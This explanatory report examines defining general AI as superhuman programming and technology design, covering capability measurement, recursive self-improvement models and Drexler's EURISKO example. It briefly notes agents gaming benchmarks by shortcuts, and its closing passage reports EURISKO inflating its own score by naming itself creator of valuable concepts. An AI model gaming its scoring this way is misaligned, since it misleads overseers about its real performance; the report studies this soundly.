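# Defining General AI by Superhuman Programming and Technology Design

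## What the definition says and how it differs from a test score

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) means an AI system that can handle a very wide range of intellectual work. People disagree about how wide the range must be and how well the system must do the work. One proposal, called the design definition in this report, defines general AI as AI with superhuman ability to write programs and design technology.

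The word "general" is easiest to understand in contrast to narrow AI, which does well only at the kind of task it was built for. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 but could do nothing else. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than any scientist. *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) classes both systems as superhuman within a narrow field. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell traces the popularity of the term AGI to researchers around 2000 who thought their field had settled for single tasks such as games and wanted to revive an older ambition. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) quotes a 1958 speech in which Herbert Simon foresaw machines whose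 range of problems would be "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

Several other kinds of definition compete with this one. Alan Turing's 1950 test is whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. Definitions based on human-level cognition require a machine to match the mental versatility of a reference person, such as a well-educated adult. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Breadth definitions require competence across a list of separate abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, lists ten. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, concludes that AGI is "a family of related concepts" with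 no single threshold.

### Two abilities and an "and"

The design definition has no canonical text, and its two halves, programming and technology design, have separate histories. Two of the definitions that Sarma and colleagues collect come close to it. One sets the threshold at automating all or nearly all AI research and development, which is largely a matter of writing and testing programs. The other sets it at automating scientific research, and derives from a phrase by the philanthropist and writer Holden Karnofsky, "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". *Can Machines Design?* (2018) combines both abilities by sketching a self-improving system that could design complex hardware or software. But it adopts the AGI field's usual account of intelligence as general problem-solving, and treats design as something such a machine could do rather than as the test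 of whether it is general.

"Writing programs" covers everything from a twenty-line puzzle solution to an operating system. "Designing technology" is at least as broad, covering everything from a bracket to a jet engine. On a natural reading, it includes only the design, so a system that designed a better engine would qualify even if people had to make the parts.

The definition requires both superhuman programming and superhuman technology design, so a system that writes better software than anyone alive but cannot design a decent pump does not meet it. If skill at programming brings skill at engineering with it, requiring both makes little difference to when general AI arrives. If it doesn't, general AI arrives only when the slower of the two abilities does.

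A system could also meet the definition and be hopeless at many other things, such as negotiating a lease or comforting a patient. *AI as IA* (2025) describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's category of "domain-specific" superintelligence, meaning a system that vastly surpasses people in one field and has no use outside it, and gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who holds the design definition therefore needs to explain why programming and engineering are unlike chess. The obvious candidate is that programs and devices can do further jobs, while a chess move has no use outside the game.

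### What "superhuman" leaves open

Helen Toner observes that people who seem to agree about AGI often differ over whether the machine should match human performance or exceed it. "Superhuman" means exceeding it, and the word also sounds exact. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a scale, published by Google DeepMind researchers in 2023, that defines a superhuman system as one that outperforms 100% of humans.

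Suppose a program beats every contestant in a five-hour programming contest. It is then given a codebase of several million lines to maintain for a year, fixing faults and adding features without breaking what already works, and it makes a mess of the job within a month. Nobody can say whether the program is superhuman at programming until the question is more specific. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds at least three hidden parameters in the phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks": which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort. For programming, it helps to split the conditions in two, making four parameters to specify, because the time and money allowed can vary separately from the amount of human help permitted.

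Burnell and colleagues propose comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This is sensible for memory or attention but not for programming, which most such adults have never tried. Richard Ngo argues in *Clarifying and predicting AGI* that beating "most humans" at coding or chess is not well defined, because laypeople have so little experience of either, so the comparison has to be with experts. A definition must still specify whether that means a typical professional, the best individual, the best team or the whole profession. "Better than everyone" is also hard to establish from a sample. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their top mark, partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is so hard to quantify. Many actual comparisons are much less careful, and *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026)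 cites reviews that found they relied on small or convenience samples of people.

Programming includes both the contest's short problems with known answers and a year of maintenance, with its vague requests and old decisions nobody wrote down. The 2023 Google DeepMind scale also leaves the choice of tasks open. Scientific American points out that the researchers did not specify which tasks to use or how many would separate a general system from a narrow one.

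**Time and money.** In *PaperBench* (2025), a test in which AI agents and people try to replicate published AI research, the winner depended on the time allowed. OpenAI's o1, now an old model, led at first, while the human participants were perhaps still digesting the paper. Its score mostly flattened after the first hour, and the humans overtook it after 24 hours. Ngo includes time in the definition. A "t-AGI" beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t, and a "(t,n)-AGI" beats any group of n people working together for that long. Ngo also expects the first system to manage tasks a hundred times longer than t to be far better than any human at tasks of length t. If that is right, AI should win contests well before it can handle year-long projects. Ngo leaves out the AI's running costs, on the view that an AI able to do a task at all will nearly always need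 only a tiny share of the world's computing power to do it. Those costs would still matter to a buyer comparing the AI with a salaried team.

**Human help.** When listing the limits of its own measurements, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, asked whether an AI's ability to do three-year tasks would mean three years with ordinary feedback from a manager or three years alone. It could not answer because none of its tasks involved going back and forth with a person. Aguilera Briones considers a definition defective if it does not address this point, because a judge cannot tell whether to count work that a person prompted and steered.

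Once all four are specified, the contest result is a modest, clear claim that the program beat everyone who entered, on that day's problems, in five hours, using whatever computing power it needed and no outside help. The design definition by itself specifies none of the four.

### Choosing the occupations that matter

In a 2016 study of AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser made the case for openly filling in a definition's blanks to suit oneself. An objector might call this cheating, and say that singling out programmers and engineers is the worst instance of it. Muehlhauser started with "high-level machine intelligence", which an earlier survey of experts had defined as AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human, and replaced the vague words with settings that a forecaster could change.

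| What the forecaster cares about | Occupations | Human comparator | Training time | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general milestone | 95% of those on the US government's list | Median-skilled paid worker | 6 months or less | 10,000 times the human's cost |
| The job market | 70% | Median-skilled worker | 12 months | The human's cost |
| Loss of control over AI | A chosen subset, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis | 90th-percentile worker | 1 month | None |

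Whether AI can do jobs like hairdressing matters little to someone worried about losing control of it. The design definition likewise leaves out such jobs and covers only software and engineering. The forecasting milestones Superhuman Coder and Automated Coder are narrower and cover only software.

Muehlhauser's argument only justifies selecting occupations to suit a particular question, though. It doesn't show that the selected occupations amount to general intelligence, and a selection that suits a question about runaway AI research may be a poor fit for one about unemployment. Muehlhauser expects a machine to be vastly superhuman at many occupations on a long list by the time it reaches human level in the last one. Two forecasters using different settings could therefore agree about every machine built between now and 2040 and still give different years for "AGI".

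### Four numbers that people quote

News about AI programming usually arrives as a number, and four kinds are common.

A **benchmark score** is the share of a fixed set of tasks that a system completes, usually graded automatically. It makes systems easy to compare, but it doesn't cover abilities outside the set and often leaves out cost. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, report that existing evaluations ignore differences in cost between AI agents and seldom catch agents that reach a good score by shortcuts. Mitchell's objection to giving machines human exams also applies to benchmarks. A person who passes the bar exam can probably do other things a lawyer does, but we can't assume that of a machine with the same score.

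A **contest rank** compares the system with named people who attempted the same problems under the same time limit. It specifies the comparison group and the time allowed far better than most benchmarks do. However, it omits the margin of victory and excludes people who didn't compete, and the problems must be short enough to fit into an afternoon.

The **time horizon** needs more explaining. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it as the time humans typically take over tasks that an AI completes with 50% success. For most of the tasks, the researchers pay skilled people to do the work and time them; for the rest they use experts' estimates or times from quality checks. They run the AI on the same tasks, then fit a curve in which the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of human time t rises:

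log-odds of success = a − b × log t

At a 50% chance the log-odds are zero, so the horizon is the t at which log t = a/b. At an 80% chance the log-odds are about 1.39, so log t = (a − 1.39)/b. Because both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at the hardest tasks, an odd result that METR acknowledges.

A two-hour horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it would take a person. It is often misread as the time an AI can work unsupervised, but the AI usually finishes much sooner. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the people used for comparison as skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average and no prior context for each task. A "two-hour task" is therefore what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who knew the project would be quicker.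 The tasks are self-contained, with success criteria a computer can check, and METR found that AI agents did worse on messier work. The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming a straight-line relationship, and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

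**Coding uplift** is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. It comes closest to what an employer wants to know, and it describes the engineer and the AI together. In an idealised case where AI takes over a share s of an engineer's work and takes up none of the engineer's time, the uplift is 1/(1 − s), so 90% gives a factor of ten. An AI could therefore provide a tenfold uplift without ever having finished a project by itself. Real uplift is lower because people spend time writing prompts, waiting and checking. According to METR, converting a time horizon into uplift would require records of those hours, from something like screen recordings. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the automation, since an AI that fails half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

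### A list of tasks and an open-ended class

A test score measures how well a system did on specific tasks under specific conditions. The design definition covers programs and devices in general, including ones nobody has thought of yet. A list of programming tasks from 1960 would not have included writing a web browser, and a machine that beat every programmer of the time on that list might or might not have been able to write one.

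To conclude from a test score that a system meets the definition, one must also assume that the tested tasks are a fair sample of the class. There are reasons to doubt this. Aguilera Briones stresses that the party claiming success often picks the tasks, and that a result is only as general as the tasks behind it. Even honest test-builders may choose unrepresentative tasks. METR mostly makes tasks that current models cannot do but might manage in a year or two, and it concedes that this could introduce selection bias. Any task that a computer can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train heavily on such tasks, so scores are most likely to overstate a system's ability on the work that is easiest to test.

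Test results are still evidence of whether a system meets the definition. If a system does clearly worse than good engineers on an ordinary, fairly chosen job, that counts heavily against calling it superhuman. Success is stronger evidence in its favour when the jobs are varied and nobody could have prepared the system for them.

The definition is most demanding on long projects, where measurements provide the least evidence. Measuring how long people take on a one-year task requires paying them to work on it for a year. Estimating the time is cheaper, but METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have no timed human attempt, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the recent trend. Either way, the project's final result has to be gradable. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. By November, METR's *AI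 R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

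## The argument from machines that improve machines

An AI system is itself a program and runs on hardware that somebody had to design. A system that programs and designs better than people do could therefore work on its own successor. Getting better at chess, by contrast, does not make a chess engine better at writing chess engines. This is probably the strongest reason for singling out programming and technology design. The process in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI again, is now usually called recursive self-improvement.

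The idea predates the term "general AI". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby, and then, for a little more money, a baby Newton. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". Good expected science to advance explosively from that point. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, which would leave people with machines useful mainly for jobs like retrieving information, but he thought this unlikely.

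### Good's premises

Three years later, Good (1965) condensed the argument to a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people could. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else.

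An intelligence explosion requires an ultraintelligent machine to design machines better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explains in *The Singularity* why we should expect this. People designed the first such machine, so a machine that is better than people at design can design a better one. The same reasoning applies to the machine it builds, and so on.

The argument depends on only one of the activities in Good's definition, designing machines. A machine that was hopeless at poetry, law and chess could still start the process if it was good enough at design. In one version of the argument, Chalmers drops the word "intelligence" and requires only a "self-amplifying" capacity, one whose increases bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to build systems that have it. Chalmers's example is programming ability. The design definition is roughly Good's definition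 limited to designing machines.

Good compares the machine with a single person, but nobody designs a computer alone. A machine could outdo every individual engineer and still be worse than the thousands of engineers whose combined work produced it. In that case, it could not design a machine better than itself until it existed in many copies.

The argument also depends on how much better each machine is than the last. Chalmers's "proportionality thesis" is the assumption that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose instead that a 10% improvement allows only a 5% improvement in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Every machine still designs a better one, as Good said, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are.

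Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but he still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that the fairly small gap in ability between Alan Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing of importance. That example doesn't help much, because it compares two people facing the same problems, whereas the worry is that the problems get harder as the machines improve.

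The argument also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. Going further requires a quantity that people already measure in agreed units, such as the computing power that a dollar buys, which Ray Solomonoff had used in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985).

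### Solomonoff's milestones

Solomonoff, who worked on the mechanisation of inductive reasoning, laid out the history and future of AI as seven milestones:

- **A:** the 1956 summer study group at Dartmouth, where the modern field began.
- **B:** a general theory of problem solving, including the kind that people call creative or insightful.
- **C:** a machine that can usefully work on improving itself. Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO had tried and failed to devise good rules of thumb for itself.
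- **D:** a machine that can read almost any English text and absorb most of it.
- **E:** a machine with problem-solving ability near a human's in the areas it was built for, presumably mathematics, science and industry.
- **F:** a machine with a capacity near that of the whole computer science community.
- **G:** a machine with many times that capacity.

Between milestones E and F, the standard of comparison changes from one person to a profession, which closes the gap that Good left. The machines get from E to F by being copied. Training the first very intelligent machine costs a great deal, but training the second costs very little because its owners can copy the first machine's memory into it. Solomonoff estimated that at most several thousand creative people advance computer science. Ten thousand copies of a milestone E machine would therefore be enough to reach milestone F, and he thought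 that building them shouldn't take much more than ten years.

Solomonoff called B the most critical bottleneck. Language models later learned to read English roughly as D requires, without anyone first producing a general theory.

### The equations

Solomonoff then asked how long it takes to get from F to G. Let c be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial members together, starting at 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1. R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, in units such that R = 1 buys the equivalent of the whole human community in one year at the starting price. Then:

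dc/dt = R x

d(ln x)/dt = A c

In the first equation, spending adds researchers, and it adds more of them when computing is cheaper. In the second, the cost of computing falls faster when the community is larger. Solomonoff set A to (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173, so that a community fixed at its starting size would double x every four years.

The second equation is the same as dx/dt = A c x. Dividing it by the first gives dx/dc = (A/R) c, and integrating from the starting point gives x = 1 + (A/2R)(c² − 1). Putting that back into the first equation leaves c on its own:

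dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2

The right-hand side grows with c squared, so once c is large each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into a finite time T, the integral of dc / (R + A(c² − 1)/2) from 1 to infinity. If the right-hand side grew in proportion to c, the community would grow exponentially and every doubling would take equally long.

| Spending rate R | T as Solomonoff printed it (years) | T by exact integration (years) |
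|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.62 | 4.52 |
| 0.1 | 11.11 | 11.00 |
| 0.01 | 21.51 | 21.38 |

The printed times are all too long by between 0.10 and 0.13 of a year, which is too little to affect the argument. Cutting the spending a hundredfold multiplies the time to reach the infinity by less than five, because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

Solomonoff's scenario used the middle row. Ten thousand machines with the computing power of a human brain would have cost about 100 billion dollars in 1985. If prices halved every four years, the same machines would cost about 100 million dollars forty years later. At ten million dollars a year, R is 0.1. Under the equation, the community then doubles after 5.3 years, but most of its growth comes near the end, when it goes from ten times its starting size at 9.8 years to a hundred times at 10.9.

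Solomonoff did not believe the predicted infinity would occur. He noted that an infinity in science usually means the equations are breaking down, and that falling prices had so far depended on radically new inventions such as the transistor and the integrated circuit. He still thought a growth factor of at least 100 was very likely, which was enough for milestone G.

None of this requires any machine to be more intelligent than a person. The number of machine researchers grows because running them gets cheaper. Chalmers therefore distinguishes Good's intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", an idea that comes from Solomonoff, and points out that either could happen without the other.

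### What recursive self-improvement means

People use the term "recursive self-improvement" for several different things. On the loosest definition, a technology improves itself recursively whenever it contributes to its own improvement, which has happened since people first used hammers to make hammers. Google DeepMind's AI agent AlphaEvolve meets this definition because it discovered algorithms that cut the training time of language models by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). On the strictest definition, the technology must have automated the whole process of its improvement.

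Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress keeps speeding up even if the number of human researchers, the supply of computing power for training and other outside inputs stop growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the stronger case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time, as c does in Solomonoff's equations. They reject Good's "unquestionably" because complete automation of AI research guarantees neither. Progress in an automated laboratory could slow down if each discovery were sufficiently harder than the last.

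### When ideas get harder to find

Solomonoff's second equation rules that out by assumption. In it, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress, and ideas don't get harder to find as more are discovered.

The historical evidence counts against Solomonoff's equation. Employment in computer programming in the United States grew about twelvefold between 1970 and 2014, according to Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If the research community grew by a similar factor, the equation implies that the doubling time of computing power per dollar should have fallen from four years to about four months. No such speedup occurred. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same pattern in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required an ever larger research effort.

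The remedy is to add two exponents:

growth rate of x = A c^λ x^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers help, and it falls below 1 if they duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β (beta), measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as x rises. Solomonoff's equation is the special case λ = 1 and β = 0.

If AI with efficiency x does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, doubling x doubles the number of AI researchers those computers can run, so c rises in proportion to x. The growth rate of x is then proportional to x^(λ − β). It rises with x when λ exceeds β, stays constant when the two are equal and falls otherwise. Economists write the condition for a rising growth rate as r > 1, where r = λ/β is the "returns to research effort". Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets the problem up this way.

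The threshold doesn't depend on assuming a fixed stock of computers. In Solomonoff's own arrangement, where money buys machines that accumulate, x grows roughly as c^((1+λ)/(1+β)) under the modified equations once c is large. The community's growth is then faster than exponential only when λ exceeds β, as before.

Forethought gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency goes to infinity by the end of the eighth month. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only if each doubling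 takes more than twice as many papers as the one before.

Progress can be fast even while it is slowing down. If the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but AI software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63% as long as the one before, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three months. Physical limits would stop this before then, since r must eventually fall as software approaches the best that given hardware can do.

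Solomonoff had a reason to expect λ to be high. In an afterthought printed with the essay, he proposes that "two experts in the same head" are better than two in the same room. People share ideas through the narrow channel of speech, whereas the parts of one large machine could have full access to one another. A machine n times as big should therefore be much more than n times as productive, which would put λ above 1. Economists normally set λ at 1 or below because their evidence comes from people.

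### Estimates of the returns

An r of 2 means that doubling the cumulative research effort doubles efficiency twice. Epoch AI and Forethought between them give central estimates for several fields:

| Field | What improved | r |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess engine | Computing time | 0.83 |
| Linear programming | Solver efficiency | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | Training compute | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | Amount of training data | 1.6 |
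| Solvers for logic puzzles (SAT) | Solver efficiency | 3.5 |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | Computing power per dollar | about 5 |
| The US economy as a whole | Productivity | 0.25 to 0.32 |

The best data come from chess. Stockfish's developers estimate how much each update improves its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. It measured research effort by counting the tests that developers ran on proposed changes. The estimate's standard error is 0.15, so the true figure could be above 1. For the other software fields, Epoch AI had only an average growth rate, in effect one data point each. The range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4.

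Some of these figures also measure the wrong thing. The argument depends on how efficiently AI runs, because that determines how many AI researchers the hardware can run at once. The computer vision figure measures training efficiency, and the reinforcement learning figure measures data efficiency.

Forethought starts from the estimates for AI software and raises them for two reasons. Other improvements, such as the tools that developers build around a model, multiply the gains from better training methods and might as much as double r. New capabilities that efficiency figures miss might double it again, giving a range of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers made all the measured progress while their supply of computing power was growing quickly, and a software-only loop would not have that help. These adjustments are judgements, and the threshold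 is well inside the final range.

Cunningham and colleagues approach the question from current AI progress. Their baseline condition adds up two effects of better algorithms on the search for further ones. The direct effect usually slows the search, because the easy ideas run out. The indirect effect is that better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more algorithms. To meet the condition, a 1% improvement in algorithms has to raise the rate of discovery by more than 1% through the two effects combined.

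They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and find that the loop sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains from using AI in coding imply about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. The loop was therefore not sustaining itself as of September 2026, but they see ample evidence that the figure has been rising and don't rule out that it will soon reach 15%. They call the calculation back-of-the-envelope. The 9% estimate may be too high, because faster coding speeds up only part of research.

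Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* examines a weakness that all these estimates share. The standard models assume research can be split up without limit, so that doubling the number of researchers always speeds progress by the same proportion. That may hold for a profession that grows by a few percent a year, but Forethought expects the first fully automated AI research to involve labour equivalent to millions of top researchers, and nobody has observed λ at that scale. The Epoch AI article calls the extrapolation implausible, but still maintains that automated research would probably set off a technological explosion.

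### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

Recursive self-improvement became a fashionable phrase in 2026. *RSI Is the New AGI* collected objections to the idea, including one from Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who pointed to "data and compute bottlenecks". If every new training method needs a large trial run, a million extra AI researchers will spend most of their time waiting for the compute to test their ideas.

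In Whitfill and Wu's analysis, this depends on σ (sigma), which measures how easily researchers can substitute for computing power in AI research. If σ is above 1, clever planning can replace experiments, and the condition for accelerating growth is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power limits research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth can then accelerate only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

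They estimated σ from 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing got much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and they measured how much the companies increased their computing power per employee in response. The increase was large, giving an estimate of 2.58 for σ.

But they may have used more because the leading models had grown, and worthwhile experiments had grown with them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input is the number of experiments near the size of a leading model. It estimated σ at −0.10. Economic theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

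The two estimates are very far apart, and the data are too limited to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The second estimate also fits the data suspiciously well, because they calculated research computing from training computing and then used training computing to explain it. They point out that if the first, simpler estimate had been right, σ should not have changed when they took model size into account.

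Forethought answers the bottleneck objection by arguing that better algorithms make experiments need less compute. Once a model the size of GPT-3 can be trained on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop can run experiments at that scale. Whitfill and Wu reply in their second version that better algorithms make the research budget and the training budget go further by the same proportion, so the leading models advance too, and the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of those models stays the same.

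The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments predict what happens in large models. They sometimes do, as when OpenAI forecast certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. Forethought adds that AI researchers could catch design flaws before a run starts and stop it as soon as it has produced the important results. It is much less clear whether that would be enough to discover new methods, as opposed to forecasting how a known one scales.

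Training time is a separate obstacle, because a new generation of AI can take months to train. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could allow ten times as much effective training in a third of the time. By that reasoning, long training runs would delay an explosion but not prevent it.

People can also be the scarce input. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that must all be done, some of which only humans can currently do. If AI only gets cheaper to run, more of it goes to the tasks it already does, and the remaining human work limits total output. Raising that limit requires either more people or AI that can do the human tasks too. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) says that how much AI speeds up any field of research depends on its share of the tasks,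 its productivity at them and the severity of the bottlenecks. A system could be superhuman at nine-tenths of AI research while the other tenth still limited the overall pace.

### Why the loop might need both abilities

Nearly all the doubts above concern software improving on fixed hardware, or programming without technology design. Epoch AI notes that hardware and software have historically progressed at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets people try more complex algorithms. It also notes that acceleration from software alone requires much stricter conditions than acceleration from both together.

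Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model a wider feedback loop in which discoveries in one field help research in others and a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, when they automate all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, the model reaches a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. Such a simple simulation is poor evidence about dates, but it suggests that a modest ability to speed up work outside software could make a large difference.

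This justifies requiring technology design as well as programming in the design definition. A shortage of computing power might stall a system that is only a brilliant programmer, and a system that could also design better chips and better machines for making them would ease that shortage. But this argument only justifies including technologies that help improve AI. A definition that includes designing pumps and aircraft needs another reason for including them.

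A self-amplifying ability also does not have to be general. Cunningham and colleagues allow that AI could improve rapidly at optimising AI research while the broader abilities that matter to most of the economy lag behind. *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes a claim about the growth of *general* intelligence, and a self-improvement loop confined to programming would not establish that claim.

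Chalmers discusses the same gap. He says an explosion in programming ability would be of limited interest if skill at science or at making peace did not rise with it. He answers that the programmer needn't have those skills, so long as it can build systems that do. The design definition is a definition of general AI only if something like this is true. Whether it is true depends on how much of the work people want done could be done by machines that a good enough designer could build.

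## The argument from technological power

The feedback loop that Good and Solomonoff described is one reason to single out programming and technology design. A second reason is that people owe most of their power over nature, and over one another, to technology. A system that created technology better than people do would therefore matter enormously, even if it never improved itself and was nothing like a person.

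### Technical AI and social AI

K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised molecular nanotechnology, made this case in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Most of the book is about "assemblers", hypothetical machines the size of large molecules that would build things by placing atoms according to a design. In one chapter, Drexler considers who or what would produce the designs.

Drexler divided AI into two kinds. Technical AI deals with the physical world, and work on it leads towards automated engineering and scientific discovery. Social AI deals with human minds, and work on it leads towards machines that can pass the Turing test. He expected both to be useful but thought technical AI would speed up technology more.

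He also thought that automated engineering might come before a machine that could pass the Turing test. To pass, a machine needs knowledge and intelligence, but it also has to imitate the human versions of them, which is a separate and harder task. For example, it would have to pretend to be slow at long division. Engineering software doesn't have to imitate people, so it can design a good bridge using a method that no person would use.

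Language models could hold a convincing conversation while they were still poor engineers, because learning from huge quantities of human writing made imitation the easier task. Drexler said only that engineering might come first, and his main point doesn't depend on the order, since a new engine or weapon has the same effects whether or not its designer can hold a conversation.

Drexler expected software eventually to produce bold new designs without human help, and he remarked that it doesn't really matter whether people will call such software intelligent. His view is unusual support for the design definition, since it gives a reason to care about AI that can design technology but not about what to call it.

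### EURISKO

Drexler cited EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford University, as evidence that software could already do some creative design. EURISKO started with some concepts and a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb, for modifying and combining them. It stored the heuristics in the same format as everything else, so it could modify those too.

EURISKO's most famous results came from a war game called Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits. According to Lenat (1983), each ship has about 50 parameters, with roughly ten values for each. That makes about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship, and a fleet could contain up to a hundred different designs.

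Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game. The program then repeated a cycle:

1. It designed two fleets and simulated a battle between them, which took between 2 and 30 minutes.
2. It listed the differences between the winner and the loser, and framed several rules that would each have favoured the winner.
3. It checked those rules against the records of earlier battles. If more than one survived, it designed new fleets that followed one rule and broke the others, and made them fight.
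4. It used the winning rules to narrow the next round of designs.

Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, puts the total at some 10,000 battles.

The game's publishers had run their own computer model and concluded that the best fleet was about twenty giant ships. Most human entrants in the 1981 national tournament brought similar fleets. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle it lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and destroyed only five, but after four exchanges it had 46 left and the enemy had one. EURISKO won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, and EURISKO won again with fast, unarmoured ships. Johnson reports that the organisers then threatened to end the tournaments if Lenat entered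 and won a third time, so he stayed away.

The program beat every human entrant with Lenat's help. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleting heuristics he considered wrong and rewarding the ones he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and the program 40%, and said neither could have won alone. By his account, the program came up with all the innovative designs, but he caught mistakes that would have wasted a great deal of its time.

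The game also suited a machine designer unusually well, because its rules determined quickly and exactly how each fleet performed. Much of EURISKO's success came from finding loopholes in those rules. Under one rule, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 crew and put 101 aboard, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship. Lenat accepted that little of this might apply to real ships. He thought the program had benefited from its lack of common sense, because most human players were designing by analogy with real navies.

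EURISKO could also exploit loopholes in its own scoring. Johnson describes a heuristic whose recorded value kept rising although it did nothing useful. It had been looking for the most valuable new concepts and entering its own name as their creator.

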